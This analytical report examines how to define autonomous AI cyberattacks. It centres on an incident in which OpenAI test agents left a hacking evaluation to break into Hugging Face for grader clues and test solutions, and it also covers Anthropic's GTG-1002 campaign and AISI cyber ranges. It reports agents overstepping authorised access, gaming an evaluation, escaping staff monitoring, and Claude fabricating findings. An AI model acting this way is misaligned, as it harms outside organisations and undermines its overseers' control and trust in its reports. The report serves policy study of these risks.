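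Many of the agents stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July. METR thinks some outside process probably ended them but doesn't know what it was. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. About 700 agents had taken part. Dubach explains in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that published figures for the attack's length differ because the whole campaign took about four and a half days, but the agents were inside Hugging Face for only about two and a half.

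OpenAI first said that the agents wanted test solutions. METR concluded that most wanted clues about the grader. It used AI to classify 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and found that about 60 percent mainly wanted such clues and roughly 30 percent mainly wanted solutions or other agents' records. METR did not check these classifications closely. On either account, the agents broke into another company's systems to do better on a test.

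### When OpenAI found out

California later sued OpenAI over the attack. According to the state Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI claims it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face informed it of the attack days later.

The technical report gives a more complicated sequence. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about unusual activity in its research systems. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face confirmed on 20 July that it had replaced two of them after the attack. OpenAI learned from Hugging Face that an attack had taken place, and worked out that its own agents were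 responsible by combining its evidence with Hugging Face's. In both accounts, no one at OpenAI knew about the attack while it was under way.

Staff had seen earlier warning signs. In late May an internal team noticed an agent exchanging messages with others and reaching the internet when it was not supposed to. On 27 June on-call staff followed an alert to agents scanning the research network as part of an ExploitGym run, and advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July OpenAI found a more serious compromise of an internal system. It took that system offline, made some repairs and resumed its hacking tests two days later. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, it could have responded faster to some early signals.

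### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* that the government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The California complaint probably refers to this breach when it alleges that OpenAI's agents accessed foreign government databases containing sensitive health information.

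Much less is public about this case than about the one at Hugging Face. The missing details include what the agent had been asked to do and when OpenAI noticed. The delay in discovery still matters. Hugging Face caught its intruders within days, while the Australian government apparently did not know for about three months that it had anything to investigate.

### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed the suit in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. The first claim is under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public by claiming to test its models under strict control and constant oversight. The second claim is public nuisance, which covers conduct that endangers or disturbs a whole community. Bonta wants the court to impose penalties of $2,500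 per violation and order OpenAI to stop the harmful practices, among other remedies.

The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint's opening account doesn't define a loss of control, so we can't treat the figure as a count of attacks on outsiders. Some of the alleged incidents did affect outsiders, including the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, and RubyGems, a public library of software, according to *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026). In another alleged incident, the agents gained administrator access to OpenAI's own critical systems.

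OpenAI replied that California's suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. A spokesperson added that the company had published a detailed technical report, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The state alleges that OpenAI obstructed its investigation by answering subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages.

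The complaint's first page does not cite SB 53 among its grounds, and neither Smalley nor Stanciuc mentions a claim under it. SB 53 could still be relevant, because the Unfair Competition Law lets a plaintiff rely on breaches of other laws. The state alleges, for example, that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies, and SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. But the known damage at Hugging Face is far below SB 53's threshold for a catastrophic risk. The grounds Bonta chose also don't require the state to prove that no human was meaningfully involved. It can argue that OpenAI ran dangerous tests and misdescribed them, whether or not the agents' conduct counts as autonomous.

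### Choosing, watching and being responsible

People who say an attack happened "without humans" may mean that no human chose it or that no human watched it. Whether anyone was responsible for watching is a separate question. Four versions of a theft at Calder Freight show how one of these can be true without the others.

| How the agent comes to steal Calder's contracts | Did a person choose the attack? | Did a person watch it? | Was someone responsible for watching? |
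|---|---|---|---|
| A thief starts the agent and goes to bed | Yes | No | No |
| A thief starts the agent and follows every step | Yes | Yes | No |
| A developer's agent breaks in during a test while the staff are asleep | No | No | Yes |
| A developer's agent breaks in during a test while a researcher watches and does nothing | Not at first | Yes | Yes |

No human ordered or supervised the attack on Hugging Face. The exploit_agent attacks, if they ran as Google believes, were also unsupervised, but a human ordered them. The case of a researcher who watches an AI commit a theft and does nothing is harder to classify, because letting the theft continue is arguably a decision to allow it.

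A victim can't easily tell whether a human ordered an attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published before anyone had connected the attack to OpenAI, described it as "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". The more than 17,000 events the company had recorded were good evidence that software was carrying out the attack, but they didn't show whether a criminal had ordered it. Hugging Face assumed that an attacker was using either a hosted model with its safeguards defeated or a freely available one. Investigators applying a conduct test would need the developer's records to learn that nobody had ordered the attack.

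### Whether a supervisor who sees nothing is supervising

Supervision can mean a job or an activity. A sleeping lifeguard has the job of supervising swimmers but isn't doing it. If having the job were enough, every attack that began in an AI laboratory would count as supervised, because the laboratory always has staff responsible for its tests. A company with careless monitoring could then avoid a rule about unsupervised attacks by showing that someone was on call.

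Wording like SB 53's, which refers to conduct with "no meaningful" supervision, fits the activity better. A person should count as supervising an attack only if they would probably have learned of it in time to intervene. By that standard, OpenAI's staff did not supervise the attack on Hugging Face. They had the power to stop the agents, but they stopped the tests on 20 July, a week after the agents had lost access to Hugging Face.

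On 27 June, the on-call staff looked at what the agents were doing and decided to let them continue. One could call this supervision, but the decision concerned scanning inside OpenAI's network, two weeks before any agent entered Hugging Face, and the staff didn't have the information they would have needed to make a decision about the attack. California alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". If true, that makes the staff's decision look worse, but it doesn't mean that anyone was supervising the break-in.

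Records of an attack don't show that a human supervised it. OpenAI's systems stored the agents' actions and much of their written reasoning, so in principle someone could have read them as the attack happened. But METR received about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, and its investigators had to delegate most of the reading to AI agents, which used roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits. The agents under test didn't alert anyone, and METR's search found only three to six cases in which an agent considered telling a human about the misconduct. Automated monitoring could detect such attacks, and OpenAI reports that the safeguards it uses for its public products would have flagged this one as unsafe, but an alarm contributes to human supervision only once it reaches a person who can act on it.

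People at Hugging Face noticed the intruders and removed them. A definition that requires no human intervention should specify that only people on the attacking side count, including the staff of a developer whose system has gone astray. Otherwise it would exclude this attack and every other one that a victim manages to stop, which can't be the intention.

### Whether the test design amounts to direction

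By the tests discussed so far, the attack on Hugging Face looks like the clearest autonomous attack on record. No human chose the victim, approved any step or wanted the result. Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) states, "No human directed the attack." The agents acted against their instructions, and many recognised this. One wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Criminals' agents, by contrast, usually do roughly what their operators hope for.

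The objection is that humans caused the attack by designing the test as they did. OpenAI told the agents to hack, removed the filters that might have stopped them, and had trained the main model to persist and cooperate. It then gave many agents impossible tasks, which METR agrees contributed to the misconduct. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack joined it, which suggests that the situation strongly encouraged them to do so. On this view, calling the attack autonomous excuses the people who set up the test. The complaint makes a similar point when it dismisses "science fiction fantasies" of rogue AI.

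Causing an attack is different from directing it. If a manager gives a debt collector an impossible quota and the collector burgles a house to meet it, the quota may well have caused the burglary, but the manager chose neither the burglary nor the house. OpenAI's staff likewise chose the test and its conditions but did not choose Hugging Face as a target. The complaint is therefore consistent in calling the agents "autonomous" and blaming OpenAI for what they did.

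The agents also behaved differently from one another in ways that the design did not determine. One judged the attack malicious and stayed out of it. Another proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but dropped the idea when a third objected that this would be social engineering, which means manipulating a person to get into a system. About a quarter of the 100 agents that METR classified had joined at least partly because another agent assigned them work, which is direction, but not human direction.

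The objection is partly right, because humans had told these agents to break into something. The agents chose the target and decided to leave the test, but they did not come up with the idea of hacking. OpenAI's report describes a clearer case that began with a harmless task. On 8 May, an agent assigned to complete a spreadsheet could not open the files it needed, so it tried to break into an internal server to get them. The attempt failed, but if it had led to a break-in at another company, it would have been very hard to describe the spreadsheet task as an order to attack.

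### Why a rule about criminals might miss these cases

A rule written with criminals in mind will probably refer to operators, users or malicious actors. Google's Stage 5 and Sophos's gradient both assume a human operator, but the Hugging Face attack had no such operator. If a rule applied only when "a malicious actor uses an AI system to attack without further human involvement", OpenAI could truthfully say that the rule did not cover this attack, because no malicious actor had used the AI system.

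Such a rule might also apply only to released models, because criminals can't normally use the others. It would then exclude the model that did most of the attacking, which was never meant for release. The usual detection methods don't cover unreleased models either. Anthropic found the 2025 espionage campaign by monitoring its customers' activity, but an agent in an internal test has no customer account to monitor or ban.

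Capability tests can also miss the problem because they measure whether a model can attack when told to, not whether it would attack a bystander while doing some other task. A model with moderate hacking skill, well below a company's threshold, could still be dangerous if it broke into other people's systems whenever a task proved difficult. Better safeguards against misuse by customers would do little to prevent this. The developer would need stronger containment and monitoring, or a change in how it trained the model.

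OpenAI stopped training the research model and models derived from it on 25 July. It describes this as part of its response to the incident, not as the result of a threshold for autonomous attacks. A mandatory rule could cover such cases with a separate provision, as SB 1047 and the early RAISE Act tried to do with their category for behaviour "other than at the request of a user". Whether that wording would apply here is still arguable, because OpenAI had asked the agents to solve hacking problems and they were trying to get credit for solving them. A clearer test would be whether anyone with the right to do so had authorised the agents to enter that victim's systems.

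## The share of the work done by AI

A rule could ignore who ordered or approved an attack and measure how much of the work people did. The best-known figure of this kind is Anthropic's estimate that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work in GTG-1002, a 2025 espionage campaign. A rule could, for example, count an intrusion as autonomous if AI did at least 90 percent of the work.

### Where the estimate comes from

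Anthropic inferred the estimate from the campaign's tempo, the volume of requests and the patterns of activity. It published no counting method, so nobody outside the company can repeat the calculation.

The evidence shows that software did much of the work. At its peak, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second, which no person could match. (Anthropic's shorter post first gave the rate as thousands per second, and Anthropic corrected it the next day.) Claude also took in far more data than it wrote out, which suggests that it was analysing stolen files itself rather than explaining them to a person. But neither observation shows what percentage of the work Claude did. The request rate would be the same whether people contributed a tenth of the total effort or half.

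It is also unclear what the estimate is a percentage of. The full report applies it to "tactical work" and puts the human part at 10 to 20 percent of "total effort", while the shorter post applies it to "the campaign". Tactical work is the hands-on part, such as scanning networks, writing exploits and trying passwords. It excludes choosing the victims, inventing the cover story and building the orchestration framework. Total effort should include those tasks too, so it is odd that the two figures add up to 100 percent.

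The percentage leaves out a substantial amount of human work. Anthropic's Jacob Klein said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that building the framework was the hardest part of the system and was "human intensive". Anthropic could see only what passed through Claude, so it could not directly measure the time people spent building the framework or checking passwords by hand. Irregular points out that attackers can also split an operation among several AI providers, in which case one provider's records would omit some of the AI's work too. The percentage could therefore be too high or too low.

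### Critics and Anthropic's reply

Most of the criticism in November 2025 concerned evidence. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, traces such as internet addresses that help others recognise the same attacker. An offensive security specialist known as djnn, quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, objected that outsiders could verify very little and could not confirm which tools the attackers had used. Dan Tentler, a co-founder of the security company Phobos Group, wanted to see logs, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*.

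Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign. But she also raised the objection most relevant to the estimate, that nobody outside the company knew how often humans had to intervene or which tasks ordinary tools could have done just as well.

Other critics thought Anthropic had oversold the campaign. Heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reported that the researcher Daniel Card called the announcement a marketing stunt. Toby Lewis of the security company Darktrace, quoted in SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), said the AI coordinated standard hacking tools, so an operator could give orders in plain language instead of writing scripts. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people so that regulators would restrict open-source models. His accusation concerns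 motive and doesn't affect whether Anthropic's figure for the AI's share of the work is right.

Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms and research labs. He agreed that the campaign was not fully automatic, and estimated that the same work would have taken a team of about ten without AI. In June 2026 he and two colleagues published some of the technical detail that critics had asked for. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes, for example, how the attackers ran Claude Code on Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with hacking tools. It does not explain how Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work.

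### The same work in different units

The human share of an operation is the part of the work that people did, in some stated unit:

human share = human units ÷ all units

Anthropic's report gives times for two worked examples. In the first, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and people spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing and approving. The human share of the total time was between 0.8 percent, if the shortest review went with the longest AI run (2 of 242 minutes), and 14 percent, if the longest review went with the shortest run (10 of 70 minutes). In the second example, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours extracting a database and people spent 5 to 20 minutes, so the human share was between 1.4 and 14 percent. If longer runs needed longer reviews, the share in both examples was probably between 3 and 5 percent.

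The same report also lists what Claude and people each did. In the exploitation example, Claude took 14 actions and people took 2. In the database example, Claude took 9 and people took 2. These counts depend on how finely the list divides the work. Claude's 14 actions in the exploitation example appear under five task headings, and counting each heading as one action would raise the human share from 12.5 to 29 percent.

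Someone who thinks only the big decisions matter could count just two, whether to exploit the flaw and whether to take the data, and people made both. According to Anthropic's June study, a human also directed the final download to the attacker's machine, although Claude issued the commands. The download is therefore Claude's work if we count actions but the operator's if we count decisions.

| Unit | Human | AI | Human share |
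|---|---|---|---|
| Active time, exploitation | 2–10 minutes | 1–4 hours | 0.8–14% |
| Active time, database | 5–20 minutes | 2–6 hours | 1.4–14% |
| Listed actions, exploitation | 2 | 14 | 12.5% |
| Listed actions, database | 2 | 9 | 18% |
| Decisions to exploit and to exfiltrate | 2 | 0 | 100% |

Measuring the share by time also makes slow agents look more autonomous. If an operator spends ten minutes on an attack, the human share is 14 percent when the agent takes one hour and 4 percent when it takes four. A faster model would therefore raise the human share even though the operator did the same amount of work.

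Whether an operator's waiting time counts as human work is also debatable. According to CyberScoop, the GTG-1002 operators mostly worked from nine to six and took weekends off. An unattended system could have continued through the night, so people were probably at their desks for much of the time that Claude was running. If an operator is present throughout a four-hour run and the rule counts those hours, the human share is about half.

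Including the setup can change the result even more. Suppose three programmers spend six weeks, or 720 hours in total, building a framework, and each attack then takes half an hour of human work and six hours of AI work. With 30 victims, the framework adds 24 hours of human work per victim, and the human share is 80 percent. With 3,000 victims, it adds about 14 minutes per victim, and the human share falls to 11 percent, although the agents do the same work in each attack.

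### Counting techniques

A catalogue maintained by outsiders would at least stop an interested party from inventing its own units for measuring the work. MITRE, the non-profit organisation behind ATT&CK, has an entry for GTG-1002 with 26 rows. In 22 of them, Claude Code does the work. The other four mention only what the attackers did themselves: running servers, obtaining hacking tools, getting access to Claude and logging in with stolen credentials. By this count, the AI share is 85 percent, in the middle of Anthropic's range.

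The match is weak confirmation, since MITRE relied on Anthropic's account. One of the four rows is also doubtful, because Anthropic's full report attributes the logins to Claude. Counting that row as the AI's work reduces the human share to 12 percent.

A bigger drawback is that each technique counts once, however much work it took. Getting access to Claude counts as much as mapping a victim's entire network. Guru and colleagues count 30 techniques for GTG-1002, more than the median of 16 among the 832 banned accounts they studied, but several low-risk accounts had more than 30. Across all the accounts, the number of techniques had a correlation of only 0.27 with Anthropic's own risk score, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

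### Prompts and commands in the Mexican breach

The work in the breach of nine Mexican government agencies can be counted because, according to Check Point Research, researchers recovered records from servers the attacker controlled. The operator's share was 17 percent, counting each of the operator's 1,088 prompts and each of the AI's 5,317 commands as one unit.

The AI's share of the work was therefore 83 percent, which is within Anthropic's range for GTG-1002. But the operator in Mexico typed an average of 32 prompts per session over 34 sessions, while the GTG-1002 operators made perhaps four to six important decisions per victim. A rule based only on the percentage would treat a closely directed attack and a lightly supervised one as equally autonomous.

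Other figures from the case change the result considerably. Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1 to Exfiltrate Hundreds of Millions of Mexican* reports that the attacker also used OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which wrote 2,597 reports about the stolen server data. If each report counts as an AI action, the human share drops to 12 percent. The article also reports that Claude ran about 75 percent of the remote commands. If the 5,317 commands are that 75 percent, roughly 1,770 more came from elsewhere. If the operator typed all of those, the human share rises to 35 percent.

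Prompts also vary greatly in how much direction they give. One might be a single word, while another gave Claude a 1,084-line hacking manual. According to Check Point Research, the operator put such a guide into a file that Claude Code loads at the start of every session. That one act influenced everything that followed, including steps Claude took without a prompt, such as extracting a server's password file.

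The AI's commands varied just as much in importance, but a count of commands gives choosing a server to attack the same weight as listing the files in a folder. *AI in the Breach*, by the industrial security company Dragos, examines the part of the campaign that hit a water utility serving the Monterrey area. The operator had asked Claude to explore the utility's office network. Claude found a server connected to the industrial systems, recognised its importance without help and ran a large password-guessing attack against it. The attack failed, but success might have given the operator a route to the equipment that controls the water supply.

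### Skilled hours and weighted steps

A better unit might be the time an experienced hacker with ordinary tools would have needed for the same task. A scan of thousands of addresses would count for a few minutes, because the hacker could start it with one command. Writing software would count for much more. At the water utility, Claude wrote a 17,000-line program with 49 modules, and Dragos estimates that AI reduced days or weeks of tool development to hours.

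Klein's comparison with a team of ten is a rough estimate of this kind. If one operator did the work of ten people over the same number of days, the human share would be 10 percent, and if two operators did, it would be 20 percent. These figures match the ends of Anthropic's range, but Anthropic has not said that it calculated the range this way or how many operators there were. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) similarly describes campaigns that would have required many skilled operators a year earlier.

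Skilled hours are harder to measure than prompts or commands because someone has to estimate them for each task. Some tasks are also ones that people realistically wouldn't have done. No criminal would have paid people to write 2,597 reports on stolen server data, so counting all the hours people would have needed to write them would exaggerate the AI's contribution.

Weighting steps by their consequences again gives very different results. In this example, an agent does everything in the Calder Freight intrusion except choose what to steal. The hours and the shares of harm are invented.

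| Step | Who does it | Hours for a skilled person | Share of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan the network | Agent | 0.5 | 0% |
| Find the flaw in the booking form | Agent | 6 | 0% |
| Write and use the exploit | Agent | 4 | 10% |
| Find the backup password | Agent | 1 | 5% |
| Reach the accounts server | Agent | 3 | 15% |
| Choose the contracts and order the theft | Operator | 0.5 | 70% |

The human share is 17 percent if all six steps count equally, 3 percent if measured in skilled hours, and 70 percent if weighted by harm. Weighting by harm fits the intuition that the theft matters more than the scan, but a rule would have to set the weights, and reasonable people would choose different ones. Evaluators can settle part of this in advance by listing the steps, which investigators of a real attack can't do. UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*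 lists them for simulated attacks of 32 and 7 steps.

### Whether to set a threshold at 90 percent

A percentage is attractive because investigators could calculate it instead of arguing about what counts as "meaningful" involvement. It also relates directly to how many victims a team can attack. If each attack takes a fixed amount of work, a team that cuts its own share from 20 percent to 10 percent can attack twice as many victims, and one that cuts it to 1 percent can attack twenty times as many.

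But the same arithmetic is a reason not to use a percentage. Anthropic's range of 80 to 90 percent covers a twofold difference in how many victims a team could attack, and a 90 percent threshold would fall at the top of that range. Going from 99 to 99.9 percent allows ten times as many attacks, though the percentage barely changes. Human hours per victim would measure the labour more directly and would not change just because the agent worked more slowly.

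A more basic problem is that ordinary software already does most of the actions in a typical attack. A port scanner, for example, tries the numbered channels, or ports, through which a computer accepts connections. Each machine has 65,535 ports for the most common type of connection, so if Calder has 20 machines, one command to scan them all produces more than 1.3 million attempts. A hacker who then did everything else by hand, in 500 commands, would account for about 0.04 percent of the actions. By that measure, human hackers were passing a 90 percent threshold for automation decades before they had language models.

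A rule could count only the AI's share of the work, since a port scanner isn't AI. The work then has to be divided among people, AI and ordinary software, and a low human share no longer implies a high AI share. Check Point Research describes an operation called Bissa Scanner, in which conventional software scanned millions of websites and broke into more than 900. The operator used AI to understand and repair the scanner's code and to decide which victims were most valuable. The human and the AI probably each performed a tiny share of the actions.

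The rule would also need to specify whether an agent that starts the scanner has taken one action or 1.3 million. This would matter a great deal for GTG-1002, because the attackers relied overwhelmingly on standard open-source tools.

The unit matters much less if nobody takes part after the launch. If the exploit_agent attack ran as Google believes, the human share was zero in every unit once the system had started. Otto adds that such tools leave noisy traces, so investigators may have plenty to count, but a rule doesn't need a percentage to deal with an attack in which people did nothing after the launch.

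People who do only a small share of the work in an attack can still have real control over it. SecureWorld reports Klein's examples of what the GTG-1002 operators typed, including "Yes, continue", "Are you sure about that?" and "Don't continue". The last suggests that the operators sometimes refused to let the AI continue. That instruction takes a second or two to type and adds one action to a count of thousands, but it could end the attack on a victim.

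## Recovery from errors, and whether the humans were needed

A person who does almost none of the work in an intrusion may still rescue it when something goes wrong. In the attack on Calder Freight, the operator gave the agent a hint at the backup machine. Though it took only seconds to type, the hint was essential if the attack would have stalled without it, but only saved time if the agent would have found its own way past the problem. Recovery means noticing that a step has failed, or that a belief is false, and finding another way without human help.

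### How attacks go wrong

Failures differ in how easily an agent can notice them and in what it takes to repair them.

| Failure | Example at Calder Freight | How the agent could notice | What a repair takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A command that errors | The exploit crashes because the web server runs an older program than the agent expected | An error message appears | Rewriting the command |
| A false belief | The agent reports that it has copied the contracts, but the files are blank templates | Only by opening the files | Checking its own results |
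| A dead end | The web server holds no passwords and connects to nothing useful | It runs out of things to try | Going back a phase and choosing another route |
| A lockout | An administrator sees strange logins and changes the backup password | Logins that used to work now fail | A new way in, while someone is looking for the intruder |
| Loss of accounts or servers | The AI company bans the account that runs the agent | It can't, because it has stopped running | New accounts, money and something to restart the agent |

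False beliefs can do more damage than errors because the agent bases later steps on them. An agent that wrongly thinks it has the contracts may delete its traces, leave the network and report success. Losing the account it runs on stops the agent altogether, so hacking skill can't help it recover. An orchestration framework could hold spare accounts and switch between them automatically, but a person would probably have to open those accounts first. The ARTEX operator did this kind of repair by hand, switching to Chinese models when Anthropic's safeguards interfered.

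### Who deals with the failure

The best-known standard for self-driving cars, J3016, separates two of its six levels of automation by whether the car or a person must handle failures. It is published by SAE International, a professional body for engineers. At Level 3, the car does all the driving in certain conditions, such as slow motorway traffic, but a person must be ready to take over when the car signals. At Level 4, the car must also handle its own failures, usually by pulling over and stopping, so everybody on board can be asleep. The amount of driving the car does doesn't separate these levels, so a car that goes 500 miles before it needs help is still at Level 3 if somebody had to be ready to take over the whole way.

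An agent that does 99 percent of the work at Calder but waits for its operator whenever a password fails would resemble a Level 3 car, because the operator would have to be available for every victim. An agent that deals with the failed password itself is closer to Level 4.

The comparison is imperfect because a car that stops safely at the roadside has handled its failure well enough to meet the standard, whereas an agent that stops halfway through Calder's network has stolen nothing. Recovery in an intrusion therefore demands more than Level 4 does. J3016 also ties each level from 1 to 4 to the conditions in which the system is designed to work, which is worth borrowing because an agent may recover well on networks like Calder's and badly on a bank's.

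### Small error rates over many steps

Suppose that an attack takes 20 steps, that each step succeeds 95 percent of the time, and that a single failure ends the attack. The chance that all 20 steps succeed is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, or 36 percent. Now suppose the agent repairs 80 percent of its failures. It rescues four-fifths of the 5 percent of steps that go wrong, so each step ends well 99 percent of the time, and the whole attack succeeds 82 percent of the time. For an attack of n steps, with a success rate of p per step and a repair rate of r:

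chance of success = (p + (1 − p) × r)^n

Recovery matters more as attacks get longer. Over 100 steps, the chance of success is 0.6 percent without it and 37 percent with it.

On the same numbers, if a person fixes whatever the agent can't, an agent with no ability to recover needs help about once per attack, while one that repairs 80 percent of its failures needs help about once in every five attacks. Across 1,000 victims, that cuts the interruptions from about 1,000 to about 200. But a criminal who doesn't care which companies they rob could refuse to help, and an agent with no recovery would still get through about 360 of the 1,000 networks by itself. An attacker who wants Calder's contracts in particular needs recovery much more.

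The calculation assumes that all steps are equally hard and that the outcome of one step doesn't affect the others. Neither assumption holds in real networks. For example, failures tend to cluster by victim. Suppose that half of all companies are so badly defended that every step succeeds, and that each step succeeds 90 percent of the time at the other half. The average is still 95 percent per step, but the agent now completes 56 percent of its attacks instead of 36 percent.

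Repeated repair attempts can also fail for the same reason. An agent that doesn't understand Calder's backup software, for example, will probably fail on its second and third attempts as well as its first. And an overall repair rate doesn't show which failures the agent can repair. If false beliefs caused a fifth of an agent's failures, and it fixed every visible error but never noticed a false belief, its repair rate would be 80 percent and better troubleshooting would not help. However, most networks offer more than one route to the same data, so a failed step is often less serious than the formula implies.

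### Invented findings and lost agents

The main recorded weakness of the AI in GTG-1002 was that it made false or overstated claims. Anthropic reported that Claude claimed access it didn't have, occasionally fabricated data, and presented some public information as "critical discoveries". The company considered the need to check every claim an obstacle to fully autonomous cyberattacks.

Claude did better at keeping track of its progress. Some operations lasted several days, and it could resume them without the operators having to reconstruct what it had done. This was probably largely because the orchestration framework stored the state of each attack outside the model.

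The checking may not have required people. A short script can test whether a stolen password opens the accounts server. Deciding whether a document is secret is harder to automate, but a separate agent could at least have checked whether it was already on the web. The operators may have checked by hand simply because that was good enough for 30 targets.

According to TechInformed, the International AI Safety Report 2026 found that agents lost track of long attacks and failed to recover from simple errors, and stated that nobody had yet reported a fully autonomous attack from start to finish. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, which introduces test scenarios covering whole attacks, reports that models commonly did well at single tasks, such as writing code or analysing a network, but failed when they had to put the tasks in order, follow a plan with branches or resolve errors that their own actions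 had caused.

### The first completed ranges

The UK's AI Security Institute built a cyber range called The Last Ones that tests this ability to keep going. It simulates a company with about 20 machines on four subnetworks. The full attack has 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The agent starts with no credentials and has to find flaws, steal credentials, move laterally and reach a protected database, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

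In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with restricted access, became the first model to finish. According to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it finished in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May, the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts.

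The compounding formula gives a rough estimate of how the success rate per step, including repairs, changed between the two versions. Completing 32 steps in 30 percent of attempts corresponds to 96.3 percent per step, and completing them in 60 percent corresponds to 98.4 percent. An improvement of about two percentage points per step was therefore enough to double the completion rate, although ten attempts are too few to measure either rate precisely.

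The number of steps in a range is a poor guide to its difficulty. Cooling Tower, the institute's other range at the time, simulates an attack on industrial equipment in only seven steps, but the earlier version of Mythos Preview never completed it because it got stuck in the ordinary office computers before reaching the industrial part. The newer version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts.

The AI Security Institute also found little sign that models become less reliable on longer tasks. Its narrower hacking tasks include six that would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. But the institute cautions that the tasks are too short to show how sharply reliability would fall on longer ones.

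Some trials in this period still needed occasional human intervention. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave Claude Code hacking challenges from an earlier study. Human participants in that study had almost never solved the harder ones, even with help from chatbots. Claude Code solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The people running it supplied no meaningful knowledge of hacking, though they did have to step in when a program stopped responding and left the agent waiting. The agent failed to recover by itself in those cases, but a timer that ends any program after ten minutes could probably have replaced the person.

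OpenAI's next generation of models was better at carrying out whole attacks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that average success on the scenarios in CyScenarioBench, which require recovery from failures along the way, rose from 27 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59 percent for GPT-6 Astra. But neither model solved any challenge in the hardest category of another Irregular test, in which models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware.

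### Zero Energy

On 1 December 2026 the AI Security Institute published results from a much harder range, which it had spent five months building. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two models compromised the network without human help in every completed run.

Zero Energy simulates the office network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes three separately administered groups of Windows machines and accounts, for corporate work, management and research. The protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for the most powerful accounts, and software on each machine that looks for malicious activity. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has no deliberately planted route through it. The security company SpecterOps helped build the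 range, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design.

Each agent started on a computer with standard hacking tools and a connection to the network, but no credentials for the company's Windows accounts. Its only instruction was to recover the password hash of the research group's main administrator account. A password hash is a scrambled form of a password, and an attacker on a Windows network can often use it in place of the password.

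| Reported in 2026 | Range | Length | Model | Runs completed successfully |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | 32 steps | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | 32 steps | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | 32 steps | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower | 7 steps | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | No set route | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
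| December | Zero Energy | No set route | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| December | Zero Energy | No set route | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6 Astra also began a twelfth run, which an unrelated technical fault cut short. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra. A model that succeeded only 78 percent of the time would still have about a one in twenty chance of twelve successes in a row, so the streak doesn't prove that the model never fails.

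The way the models worked is better evidence of recovery from errors than their score. According to Zorz, they formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. The institute had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. An agent that works like this for 15 hours on a network with no planted route will almost certainly hit errors and dead ends, and its experiments can reveal which of its beliefs are false.

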